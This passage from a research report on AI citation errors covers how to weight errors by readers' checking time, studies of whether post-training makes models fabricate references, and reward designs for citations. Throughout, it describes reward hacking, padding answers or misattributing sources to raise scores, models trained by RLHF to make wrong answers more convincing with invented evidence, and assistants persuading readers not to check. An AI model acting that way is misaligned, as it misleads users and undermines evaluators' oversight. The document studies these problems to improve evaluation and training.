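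GDPval uses the same average review time for every model, as the published ratios confirm, so a model that linked every claim to an exact passage would get no credit for being easier to check. An evaluation of citations would need to measure checking time separately for each assistant.

It also leaves out the cost of mistakes that reviewers miss. The researchers acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

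*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks and adds recorded times for experts who worked with AI. Each time includes writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. This total is closer to what people care about, but it doesn't show how much time went to checking. The study relies mainly on the times of experts working alone, partly because those don't depend on a particular AI. Checking times do, so timings collected with one assistant may not apply to the next.

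### What weighting would change

A developer who wants to lower an error count will start with the errors that are easiest to fix, which may not be the ones that take readers longest to check. Removing dead links with a program like the one by Rao and colleagues would noticeably lower the count but wouldn't fix misattributed citations. If evaluations weighted errors by checking time, developers would have more reason to work on misattribution.

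An error count also wouldn't change if the assistant pointed to exact passages, though this would cut the charity analyst's checking time to an estimated 134 minutes. By GDPval's formula, the total time would fall from 330 minutes to 254, and the assistant would make the work 1.6 times faster instead of 1.2.

An error rate can improve while the reader's work grows. If the agent added 40 sound but unnecessary citations to the charity's report, its error rate would fall from 30% to 15%, but the analyst would need 200 more minutes to check them at five minutes each.

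### Objections to weighting

Checking times vary between readers and fields, as they did in the projects that Bölücü and colleagues timed. Kalai and colleagues called it "impractical" to set penalties according to real-world harm, because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They prefer to state a penalty even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and evaluators could likewise state a checking time.

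Some of the variation in checking times also cancels out because the penalty is a ratio of times. A reader who takes twice as long over everything should use the same penalty. The ratio changes when only one of the times does, as with archive records, which can take far longer to rule out than a web page. For such cases, evaluators can publish the number of errors of each kind so that readers can apply their own times.

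Undetected errors add no checking time, but they can do the most harm. A score based only on measured checking time would improve if an assistant's errors became harder to notice.

Evaluations can partly account for missed errors by adding the time they waste. Suppose readers catch half of the misattributed citations, at 15 minutes each, and lose an hour to each one they miss. The average misattributed citation then wastes 37.5 minutes instead of 15, the penalty rises from 3 to 7.5, and the model should cite only when it is more than 88% confident. But evaluators have to guess how much time a missed error wastes, and some harms can't be measured in minutes, such as a prosecutor's reliance on a nonexistent precedent in a case against a child. Evaluations should therefore report the share of errors that readers miss as a separate result.

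Sound citations also take time to check, and they account for most of the checking time in the charity's report. If each sound citation takes five minutes and assistant A's invented citations are web pages, checking A's report takes 476 minutes and checking assistant B's takes 550, about 16% longer. Checking the errors alone takes 16 minutes for A and 75 for B, a nearly fivefold difference.

Scoring assistants on total checking time would reward them for leaving out citations, because a report with none takes no time to check. Scoring them on net time saved avoids this. Each sound citation adds the minutes it saves, each bad one subtracts the minutes it wastes, and a missing citation counts as zero. The savings should count only for claims that need a source, or an assistant could raise its score by adding unnecessary citations.

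Timing people is expensive. Reviewing one output for each of GDPval's 220 tasks would take about 400 hours at the average review time, and the GDPval paper describes the benchmark as costly to build and run. Checking citations takes much less time. At ten minutes each, 200 citations (50 sound, 50 fabricated, 50 corrupted and 50 misattributed) would take about 33 hours. If the standard deviation of the times is about equal to their mean, the 50 timings for each type give an average that is accurate to within roughly 28%. That isn't precise enough to separate two similar assistants, but it would easily distinguish errors that take two minutes to check from errors that take 15. Evaluators could also reuse the timings for several assistants, as long as the assistants' citations are equally easy to follow.

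Developers can game the weights, as over-flagging in HALLMARK shows. An assistant could also save readers time by persuading them not to check. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations made people faster but worse at noticing its mistakes. Evaluators can guard against this by giving readers reports with known errors and counting how many they miss, so that a faster check counts as an improvement only if readers still catch the errors.

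Keeping some test questions private also helps. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on its public and private questions, so there is little sign that developers have tuned their models to the public ones. This doesn't rule out other kinds of gaming, but plain error counts can be gamed in those ways too.

### What a workable score would report

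A useful evaluation would publish four things for each assistant:

1. How many of every 100 claims that need a source have a sound citation, each kind of bad citation, or none.
2. How long people take to accept a sound citation and to reject each kind of bad one, with a description of the readers and the sources.
3. What share of the bad citations those readers miss.
4. The net time saved, at several stated costs for a missed error.

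For assistants A and B, suppose that readers catch all the invented citations but miss two of the five misattributed ones. A sound citation saves five minutes, as before. Ignoring the time that readers spend on the two errors they miss, the results would be:

| | A, inventing web pages | A, inventing archive records | B, misattributing citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound citations | 92 | 92 | 95 |
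| Bad citations caught | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Bad citations missed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Net minutes saved if a missed error costs nothing | 444 | 140 | 430 |
| Net minutes saved if it costs an hour | 444 | 140 | 310 |
| Net minutes saved if it costs ten hours | 444 | 140 | −770 |

If readers had caught all five of B's errors, B would have saved them 400 minutes. If the evaluation counts no lost time for missed errors, B's measured saving is 430 minutes, because overlooking an error is quicker than rejecting it. If each missed error wastes ten hours, readers would have been better off without B's citations.

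An evaluator who can't time people checking citations could still publish how many errors of each kind they found. Most studies that check citations already sort errors this way, and a reader who knows how long each kind takes to check in their own field can calculate the total checking time.

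## Why training can encourage invented references

Poor recall alone doesn't explain why a model writes a wrong reference instead of abstaining. One explanation is that the model continues with a plausible reference when it can't recall a real one. The other is that training has rewarded answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist.

The second explanation is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a boat in a computer game that earned points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. With citations, the measure is whether an answer has references, and the aim is an answer supported by real sources. Telling the difference requires checking the references, which the people and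 programs grading answers often don't take the time to do.

Larger models and better search should fix invented references that come from poor recall, but they wouldn't remove a habit that the reward keeps reinforcing. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, which supports the idea that training reinforces the habit, but they didn't test citations.

### Clues from comparing models

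Naser suggests that two factors contribute to the differences in hallucination rates between models. Some models may have seen more academic papers in training, and some developers may have trained their models to be more cautious. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest hallucination rates and gave far fewer citations per answer than the other models, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained them to cite only when confident.

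*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compares four pairs of older and newer models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more and fabricated more references per answer in every pair, several times as many in three of them. The paper suggests this is because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without the tools, the models may keep citing and invent what they would have retrieved.

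That would explain the pattern, but the paper offers it only as a hypothesis. Models from different generations also differ in size and data, so a better test compares the same model before and after post-training.

### 900 questions in three groups

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran that test. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model, and wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. They fall into three groups of 300:

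| Group | Does a source exist? | Can the model probably recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure but real | Yes | No |
| Unanswerable | No | No |

The well-known group shows how often models fabricate when recall should be easy. In the unanswerable group, the only honest response is to give no source. The obscure sources, most of them cited between two and 49 times, help distinguish between the two explanations. Naboulsi argues that if only recall matters, models should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, because they can't produce the right source for either. If reward matters, the two groups should differ, because the honest answers differ. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on the obscure questions.

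This reasoning may not hold, because a model that can't recall a source has no obvious way to tell whether one exists. Rewarding answers that look well sourced could therefore raise fabrication just as much in both groups.

The study used 12 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training. They came from three families with openly available weights: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four stages:

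1. The *base model* has only learned to predict text.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to imitate example answers.
3. *Preference optimization* trains it on pairs of answers, towards the one marked as better.
4. The *final release* has usually had some further reinforcement learning, which uses a reward.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The prompts were the question alone and the question with one of three additions: a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for length and detail that did not mention sources. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation. A real title listed with another real paper's authors also counted as a fabricated citation, so the rates include some corrupted citations.

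### Fabrication rose in all three groups

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The checkpoints in a family share a base model and should retain roughly the same information about sources, so poor recall alone can't explain the rise.

Part of the explanation is that base models rarely cite anything. A model that cites in 5% of its answers can't fabricate in more than 5% of them. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation, and the odds of fabrication across all the questions compared with the base stage:

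| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 19% | 5% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 67% | 55% | 10 |
| Preference optimization | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |
| Final release | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17 |

Most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating examples and no reward was involved. This counts against the simplest version of the reward explanation. The example answers may have taught the models that a good answer has references, without teaching them to leave out references they can't recall. Preference optimization came with a further increase, and the last stage added no measurable increase.

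Naboulsi's main prediction was that fabrication would rise faster on obscure questions than on well-known ones, but the study found no significant difference in that direction. The first result was inconclusive because the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Computing costs had limited it to 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints. Naboulsi then added three more from the original list, which raised the chance to 83%, or 69% under the study's stricter threshold for multiple tests. With all 15 checkpoints, fabrication rose slightly more slowly on obscure questions than on well-known ones, though this difference could also be due to chance.

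The result is evidence against the idea that post-training encourages fabrication most where a source exists but is hard to recall. It is less informative about the broader idea that training rewards any answer that looks well sourced, because that idea would fit a rise in all three groups. Fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions, perhaps because it started higher and had less room to rise.

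### What happens when someone asks for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt:

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 of the original 12) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained (9 of the original 12) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base (4 of the later 15) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained (11 of the later 15) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

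Among the original 12 checkpoints, the request raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. The difference was above 40 points in law, science and medicine. With 15 checkpoints, the overall difference was 41.5 points.

The fabrication rate fell in the original base models because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so the fall isn't a sign of honesty. The added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's earlier training may have included examples of people giving instructions and getting answers, but the study didn't examine this.

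Longer answers can hold more citations, so Naboulsi compared asking for citations with asking for a long answer. In the original post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with fabrications by 28 percentage points more, so length doesn't explain the result. The number of citations explains a good part of it, because each additional citation is another chance for fabrication. Adjusting for this number in the 15 checkpoints shrank the gap between base and post-trained models from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no gap.

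Instruction-following alone could also produce this pattern. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations it can't recall may invent them even if training never rewarded invented references. The long-answer prompt can't rule this out, because a model can comply with it without citing any sources.

The results from the prompt that allowed uncertainty are also consistent with this explanation. Across the original 12 checkpoints, 32% of answers to that prompt contained a citation, compared with 68% when the models got the question alone. The effect varied a lot between checkpoints. A user can try the same instruction, but these figures don't show how many sound citations they would lose.

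### A signal inside one model

Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication inside the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using probes like those of Chen and colleagues. A probe trained on true and false statements did no better than chance at separating real citations from fabricated ones. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from new questions, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on a rough measure of each question's difficulty scored only 0.522, so the citation probe doesn't seem to be just detecting difficulty.

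At least in this small model, which Naboulsi ran in compressed form, the internal activity therefore contains information about which citations are fabricated. This doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing them, but it does suggest that poor recall isn't the whole problem, because training might be able to use that information to make the model decline to cite.

### The judge that changed partway through

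All the fabrication rates depend on software that looked up citations in databases and a judge model that searched the web for the doubtful ones. Naboulsi tested this process on 150 hand-labelled citations. It caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Only Naboulsi labelled them, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

The judge model's labeling also drifted. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the last 7,980, although the mix of questions and models barely changed. This drift makes the exact rates unreliable, but it would distort the comparisons only if it affected some models or prompts more than others. Naboulsi found no sign of that across training stages. One of the tests across prompts found a difference, but only for the prompt that allowed uncertainty.

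Separately, the database lookups confirmed some fabricated citations as real. In a sample of 20 confirmed citations, eight were fabricated. Naboulsi had the judge model recheck 6,852 confirmed citations, and the figures above include the corrections. Without them, the 47.8-point gap would be 33.5 points and the 56.7% rate would be 49.8%, but the main comparisons would still hold.

The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters and no search access, and none was a closed commercial model. The judge model checked only whether the cited works existed, so the study gives no evidence about misattributed citations.

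### Do evaluators prefer more citations?

The reward explanation requires graders to prefer answers with citations. Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the cited authors and venues looked. In pairs of answers from OLMo 2, it scored the final release above the base model 86% of the time. This fell to 52%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations.

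This shows that a grader who counts citations would favor post-trained models, but not that real graders count them. Naboulsi trained the preference model on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and mentions no human ratings. The model seems to have learned to recognize post-trained answers, which isn't the same as learning what people like.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users compared answers from two unnamed search-augmented models, and collected about 12,000 votes. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209 in the statistical model. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is common with this method, an answer one standard deviation ahead on citations would beat an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time. Training can amplify this small advantage by repeatedly rewarding the same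 feature.

In about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29). As in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations seemed to help even when they didn't support the answer. These are correlations, so people may have voted for some other quality of the answers.

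Researchers judging answers in their own fields seem less impressed by extra citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 102 researchers' 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. Having one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. A second set of 169 expert comparisons showed the same pattern.

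The two studies conflict less than they seem. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. The researchers may have disliked seeing the same few papers cited repeatedly. Both results are consistent with people liking a wide range of sources, which a model can also fake.

Developers often use judge models instead of people to rate answers. The four that Hou and colleagues tested couldn't open the sources. In the larger dataset, all four favored variety, but not all favored more citations, and one clearly favored fewer. The researchers then altered the reference lists in the smaller set of answers. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the links so that titles led to the wrong pages lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop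 was statistically significant for just two judges. A reward from such a judge would do little to discourage references whose links lead to the wrong source.

### Learning to persuade the evaluator

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically involves training a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then training the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In one task, the language model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. In a second task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes per evaluation.

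Training the model made people approve more of its answers but barely made the answers more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after the model was trained, up from 41% before. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The model had also invented evidence before training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer partly because of made-up statistics.

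This experiment had serious flaws, so it supports the reward explanation less strongly than it appears to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the text, and that the language model was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated one version of the task with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. They didn't repeat the other versions or the tests with people.

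Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because real evaluators with limited time can't check long sources either. A rater who doesn't open the citations is in much the same position as that reward model.

Withholding the text doesn't always produce reward hacking, though. When Chandna and colleagues withheld it again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The 2024 result therefore shows that training can have this effect, but not how often ordinary training does.

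### An experiment that could settle the cause

Naboulsi compared checkpoints that developers had already released, and so couldn't change the reward used to train them. To find out whether the reward causes fabrication, researchers would need to train copies of one model, varying only the reward for citations. One group of copies could get a higher reward for each citation, another only for citations to works that exist, and a third no reward for citations. Each group would need several training runs, because two runs can differ by chance.

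If the reward is a cause, the first group should fabricate more references than the third when both get Naboulsi's questions. The second group would show whether checking that cited works exist prevents the increase. The researchers should also measure how well each copy follows instructions unrelated to sources. If the groups follow those instructions equally well but fabricate at different rates, general instruction-following can't explain the difference.

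The experiment should also vary the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, since most of the rise in Naboulsi's study came at that stage. Some copies could learn from answers that always include references, and others from answers that sometimes say no source was found. If changing the examples alone removed most of the fabrication, the examples would matter more than the reward.

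## Training rewards that penalize unverifiable references

Several research groups have trained models with rewards that depend on citations. The best-documented design penalizes an invented source more than a missing one, but it penalizes a real source that doesn't support the claim no more than a missing one. None of the designs includes the reader's time in the reward.

The main experiments in this section used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show which rewards OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their assistants. The experiments all use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same question and makes the above-average answers more likely. Only the differences between rewards matter, so if an answer with an invented source gets the same reward as one that leaves the source out, training doesn't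 favor either.

### How DR Tulu scores citations

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe how they trained a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. The agent's searches return short snippets of text, each with an ID. When the agent writes its answer, it tags each claim with the IDs of the snippets that support it. Software and a judge model then score three things:

- **Valid IDs:** the share of cited IDs that match a snippet the searches returned. An answer with no citations gets 0.
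- **Support:** 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation gets 0 if the judge decides that it needs one, and 1 otherwise.
- **Relevance:** 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

Each claim gets an F1 score, which is high only if support and relevance are both high:

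F1 = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

The citation reward is then:

0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid IDs

### One answer scored four ways

Suppose an answer makes five claims. Four have sound citations to different snippets, and the agent has found nothing to support the fifth. The agent can invent a snippet ID, cite a real snippet that doesn't support the claim, give no source, or leave the claim out. The last row of the table shows a sound citation for comparison.

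| What the agent does with the fifth claim | Average F1 | Valid IDs | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a source | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cites a real source that doesn't support it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Gives no source | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Leaves the claim out | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cites a sound source | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Inventing a source therefore lowers the score more than omitting it, and omitting the whole claim doesn't lower it at all. The agent could also write that it found no source, which would score 1.00 if the judge decides that this sentence needs no citation.

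The extra penalty for inventing a citation instead of omitting it is small in long answers. DR Tulu's answers had about 36 citations each on one benchmark. If 35 IDs are valid and one is invented, the invented ID lowers the reward by only 0.011 more than a missing citation would. The extra penalty applies only to tagged citations. An agent that names an imaginary paper in its prose, without a tag, gets the same score as one that gives no source.

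Misattribution is a bigger gap in the design. For a claim that needs a source, attaching a real snippet never scores worse than attaching nothing, and it scores better if the judge is lenient. If the judge decides the snippet partly supports the fifth claim, the reward rises from 0.88 to 0.96. In an answer with one claim, an irrelevant snippet scores 0.4, while no source and an invented source both score 0. But an irrelevant source is usually worse for the reader than none, because it takes time to reject.

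An agent can also raise its reward by padding an answer without fixing its mistakes. Sentences that need no citation get a perfect F1, so adding five sentences of filler to the answer with the invented source raises its reward from 0.80 to 0.86. If the agent instead adds five easy claims with sound citations, the reward rises to 0.90, but the reader still has to deal with the invented source and has five more citations to check.

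### What changed during training

DR Tulu's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5% at the end of reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. Its answers also covered more of what the benchmark's graders looked for, so the agent didn't improve its citations by saying less.

It's less clear how much of this came from the citation reward. DR Tulu also had a *rubric* reward, which scores an answer against a list of criteria for that question. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two after 650 steps and switched off the citation reward in one branch. At step 1,300, that branch had a slightly higher average score across four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6). But both branches had trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so this shows only that the agent could score about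 as well for a while after the reward was switched off.

In the main run, the researchers also switched the reward off at step 650, because it had stopped improving and the judge's checks were slowing training dramatically. They switched it back on at step 3,350, after the agent's citations had got worse. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, report scores for two earlier versions of the agent, which help show what happened:

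| Training steps | Citation reward at that point | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Off | 90.6% | 76.1% | 84.8 |
| 1,900 | Off | 88.6% | 73.7% | 89.6 |
| 4,000 | On again | 90.5% | 71.6% | 92.4 |

The answers covered more of the criteria over time, but the share of their claims with full support fell. Precision recovered by the end, but recall didn't. The differences are a few points on 100 questions, so some of this could be chance. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' reason for switching the reward back on.

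In some answers, the agent also scored well by copying retrieved text word for word, which makes a citation almost certain to match its source but doesn't make the answer better. During DR Tulu's training, a language model can add rubric criteria that penalize behavior like this.

The scores are also limited because the judge reads only the stored snippet, not the whole source. A snippet can support a claim that the source's next paragraph qualifies. Under one of the paper's evaluation prompts, when only a source's title is available, the judge is supposed to count the source as supporting if the title suggests it is likely to be relevant, so a reader who opens that source may find nothing to back the claim.

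### When a claim is worth more than its source

A citation reward is usually only part of the total. Zhu and colleagues trained a similar agent, DeepRubric, and published the weights:

total = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The citation part is again 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × a score for how the citations look. That score includes the share of valid IDs, but it also rewards evenly spread citations and rises with the number of distinct valid sources, up to six. An agent with fewer than six sources therefore gains a little by adding any real snippet, whether or not it supports the claim.

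The rubric part matters more. Each training question has seven criteria on average, so if they count equally, satisfying one is worth 0.5/7, or about 0.07. Suppose the fifth claim satisfies a criterion, and the citations are evenly spread. The last column shows how the total reward compares with leaving the claim out:

| What the agent does with the fifth claim | Citation reward | Change in total reward |
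|---|---|---|
| Invents a source | 0.78 | +0.032 |
| Cites a real source that doesn't support it | 0.87 | +0.050 |
| Gives no source | 0.85 | +0.047 |
| Leaves the claim out | 0.97 | 0 |
| Cites a sound source | 0.99 | +0.074 |

The agent now scores higher by making the claim with an invented source than by leaving it out. If the claim might be wrong, including it with an invented source still raises the expected reward whenever the agent is more than about 55% sure that the claim will satisfy the criterion. With a real source that doesn't support the claim, the threshold falls to 30%. I calculated these figures from the published weights, and they would change for a criterion that counts for less. More generally, a reward for coverage can outweigh a citation reward that is sensible on its own.

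The obvious fix is to give a claim rubric credit only if its citation holds up when checked. DeepRubric's rubric judge doesn't do this. It receives the answer and, for factual criteria, evidence the researchers collected beforehand, but it isn't instructed to look at the sources the agent cited.

The rubric judge can miss false claims too. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. For 46 of the reports (6.1%), the judge scored the original no higher than the corrupted version. This happened for 99 reports (13.2%) when a model had written the rubrics from the question and search results, which is the usual method. One likely reason is that a handful of criteria can't cover every fact in a long report.

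The citation judge is also lenient. Its instructions count a statement as "fully supported" if the snippet supports *most* of it. A sentence with four facts, one of them invented, could get full marks, although it would fail the Fact Check test that PwC's researchers used.

Despite these gaps, DeepRubric's citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% during reinforcement learning, and its recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Coverage also rose, but the researchers didn't train a version without the citation reward, so the reward's contribution to these gains is unknown.

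### Paying for evidence only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tie citations to the answer more tightly. They trained agents on puzzle-like questions that have one short answer but take several steps to solve. A language model first splits each question into the facts that a full solution must establish. The agent gets credit for a fact only if it passes three tests:

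1. The answer names every person, place or thing that the fact involves.
2. The text the agent retrieved from its cited pages fully supports the fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

Under citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), a wrong answer gets nothing, however good its citations are. A correct answer gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the facts it supports, relative to the best answer in its group.

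Under this reward, an agent that can't support a claim gets the same score whether it invents a source, misattributes the claim, gives no source or leaves the claim out. If the question requires five facts and the best answer supports all of them, an agent that supports four gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, however it handles the fifth. The reward therefore encourages the agent to find real evidence but not to admit when it has found none.

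The judge also pools the text from all the cited pages before checking whether it supports each fact. If the agent attaches each citation to the wrong sentence, every fact can still pass, and the reader has to work out which page supports which fact.

Even so, the reward improved how well the agents backed up their answers. On questions that all the agents solved, the average solution required 10.1 facts:

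| Training of the 30-billion-parameter agent | Facts fully named | Facts supported | Named but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Plus a reward for correct answers only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Plus CaRR | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence worse, because the agent learned to take shortcuts and guess from the last few clues. Adding CaRR reversed this and made answers more accurate. On the hardest benchmark, agents that could use a long context had an accuracy of 24.8% with CaRR and 18.9% without it.

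The gains depended on keeping the citation part of the reward small and conditional. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0.3 to 0.5 in their smaller agent, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. It fell further when wrong answers could also earn citation credit. When the reward didn't check that facts were connected to the answer, the agent learned to collect well-supported but irrelevant ones. The reward also counts at most 20 cited pages per answer, so an agent can't earn credit by citing everything it finds.

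In a manual check of 164 facts, the judge was right on 95.1%. At that accuracy, a judge would make about two mistakes in an answer with 36 cited claims. GRPO rewards the highest-scoring answers, so it will sometimes reinforce an answer that scored well because the judge made a mistake.

### Choosing only from real papers

A system can also rule out invented sources. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model passages from scientific papers with one citation removed. The model searches a scholarly index and can only pick a paper from the results.

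The reward is 1 if the model picks the paper that the author cited, and 0 otherwise. Training raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages. A wrong paper and no paper both earn 0, so a model that is 5% sure still does better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues criticize this incentive in benchmarks, and here it encourages the model to cite a wrong paper rather than none.

The accuracy figure isn't a direct measure of how many citations are sound. Some papers counted as wrong may support the passage as well as the one its author cited, and authors sometimes cite papers that don't support what they wrote. Choi and colleagues treat finding the source and checking that it supports the passage as separate steps.

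### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other researchers have built rewards that score abstaining above a wrong answer, though they tested them on factual answers and not on citations. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a binary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

The binary and three-level rewards differ when the model can't answer a question. Suppose it tries twice, guessing wrongly once and abstaining once. Under the binary reward, both attempts score −1, so they give no training signal. Under the three-level reward, the wrong guess scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, which is above the average of the two, so abstaining becomes more likely. If a third attempt is correct, training favors that answer over abstaining.

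The table shows averages over four sets of questions. The abstention rates are what remains after right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval, prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| The same, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| The same, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without retrieval, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
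| The same, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the three-level reward, Llama gave 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, but also 7.8 fewer right ones. If citations followed the same pattern and each sound one saved five minutes, the three-level reward would save time overall as long as each bad citation wasted more than about 1.4 minutes. Qwen lost about a third of its right answers, which is a lot for a reader who wanted an answer and could have checked it quickly.

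Wei and colleagues also tried training on examples with the answer "I don't know" for questions the model had failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. The results were erratic. Qwen without retrieval abstained on 79% of questions and answered only 9.8% correctly, while Llama with retrieval abstained on just 11%. Unlike fixed examples, a reward can adjust to what the model gets right as training proceeds.

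### When nothing contradicts the answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter, all-or-nothing rule for whole answers. Software retrieves passages from web pages about the question, and a judge model checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that gave no partial credit reduced the rate of false claims in its long answers by 39.3%. On two sets of short questions, the model gave 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers. Its long answers kept nearly the same number of correct claims, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%. A reward based on the percentage of correct claims reduced that score by 22.8%, so partial credit seems to have encouraged worse answers.

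However, the rule will usually miss invented references. Web pages rarely mention that a particular paper doesn't exist, so the judge will find no contradiction. All four versions of the five-claim answer would then score 1, as long as the fifth claim itself contradicts nothing. The rule might catch a corrupted citation if one of the retrieved passages gives the right authors.

"I don't know" also always scores 1. A separate penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior keeps the model from giving that answer every time. Chen and colleagues also stop training if the score on any test of general ability drops by more than 10%.

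### Stating confidence

A model could also state its confidence in each citation it gives. The reward could be 1 point for a sound citation or 0 for a bad one, minus the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses this form of reward for answers, in a method called RLCR.

If a citation has a 30% chance of being sound, a model that reports 30% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 points on average, while one that reports 100% scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Reporting the true probability gives the best average score. But that score is never below zero, so this reward only trains the model to label weak citations and doesn't discourage it from giving them.

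Confidence labels could still show a reader which citations to check first, if the labels proved reliable for citations. A model trained to judge its answers might not be good at judging its sources.

### Answers that are easier to check

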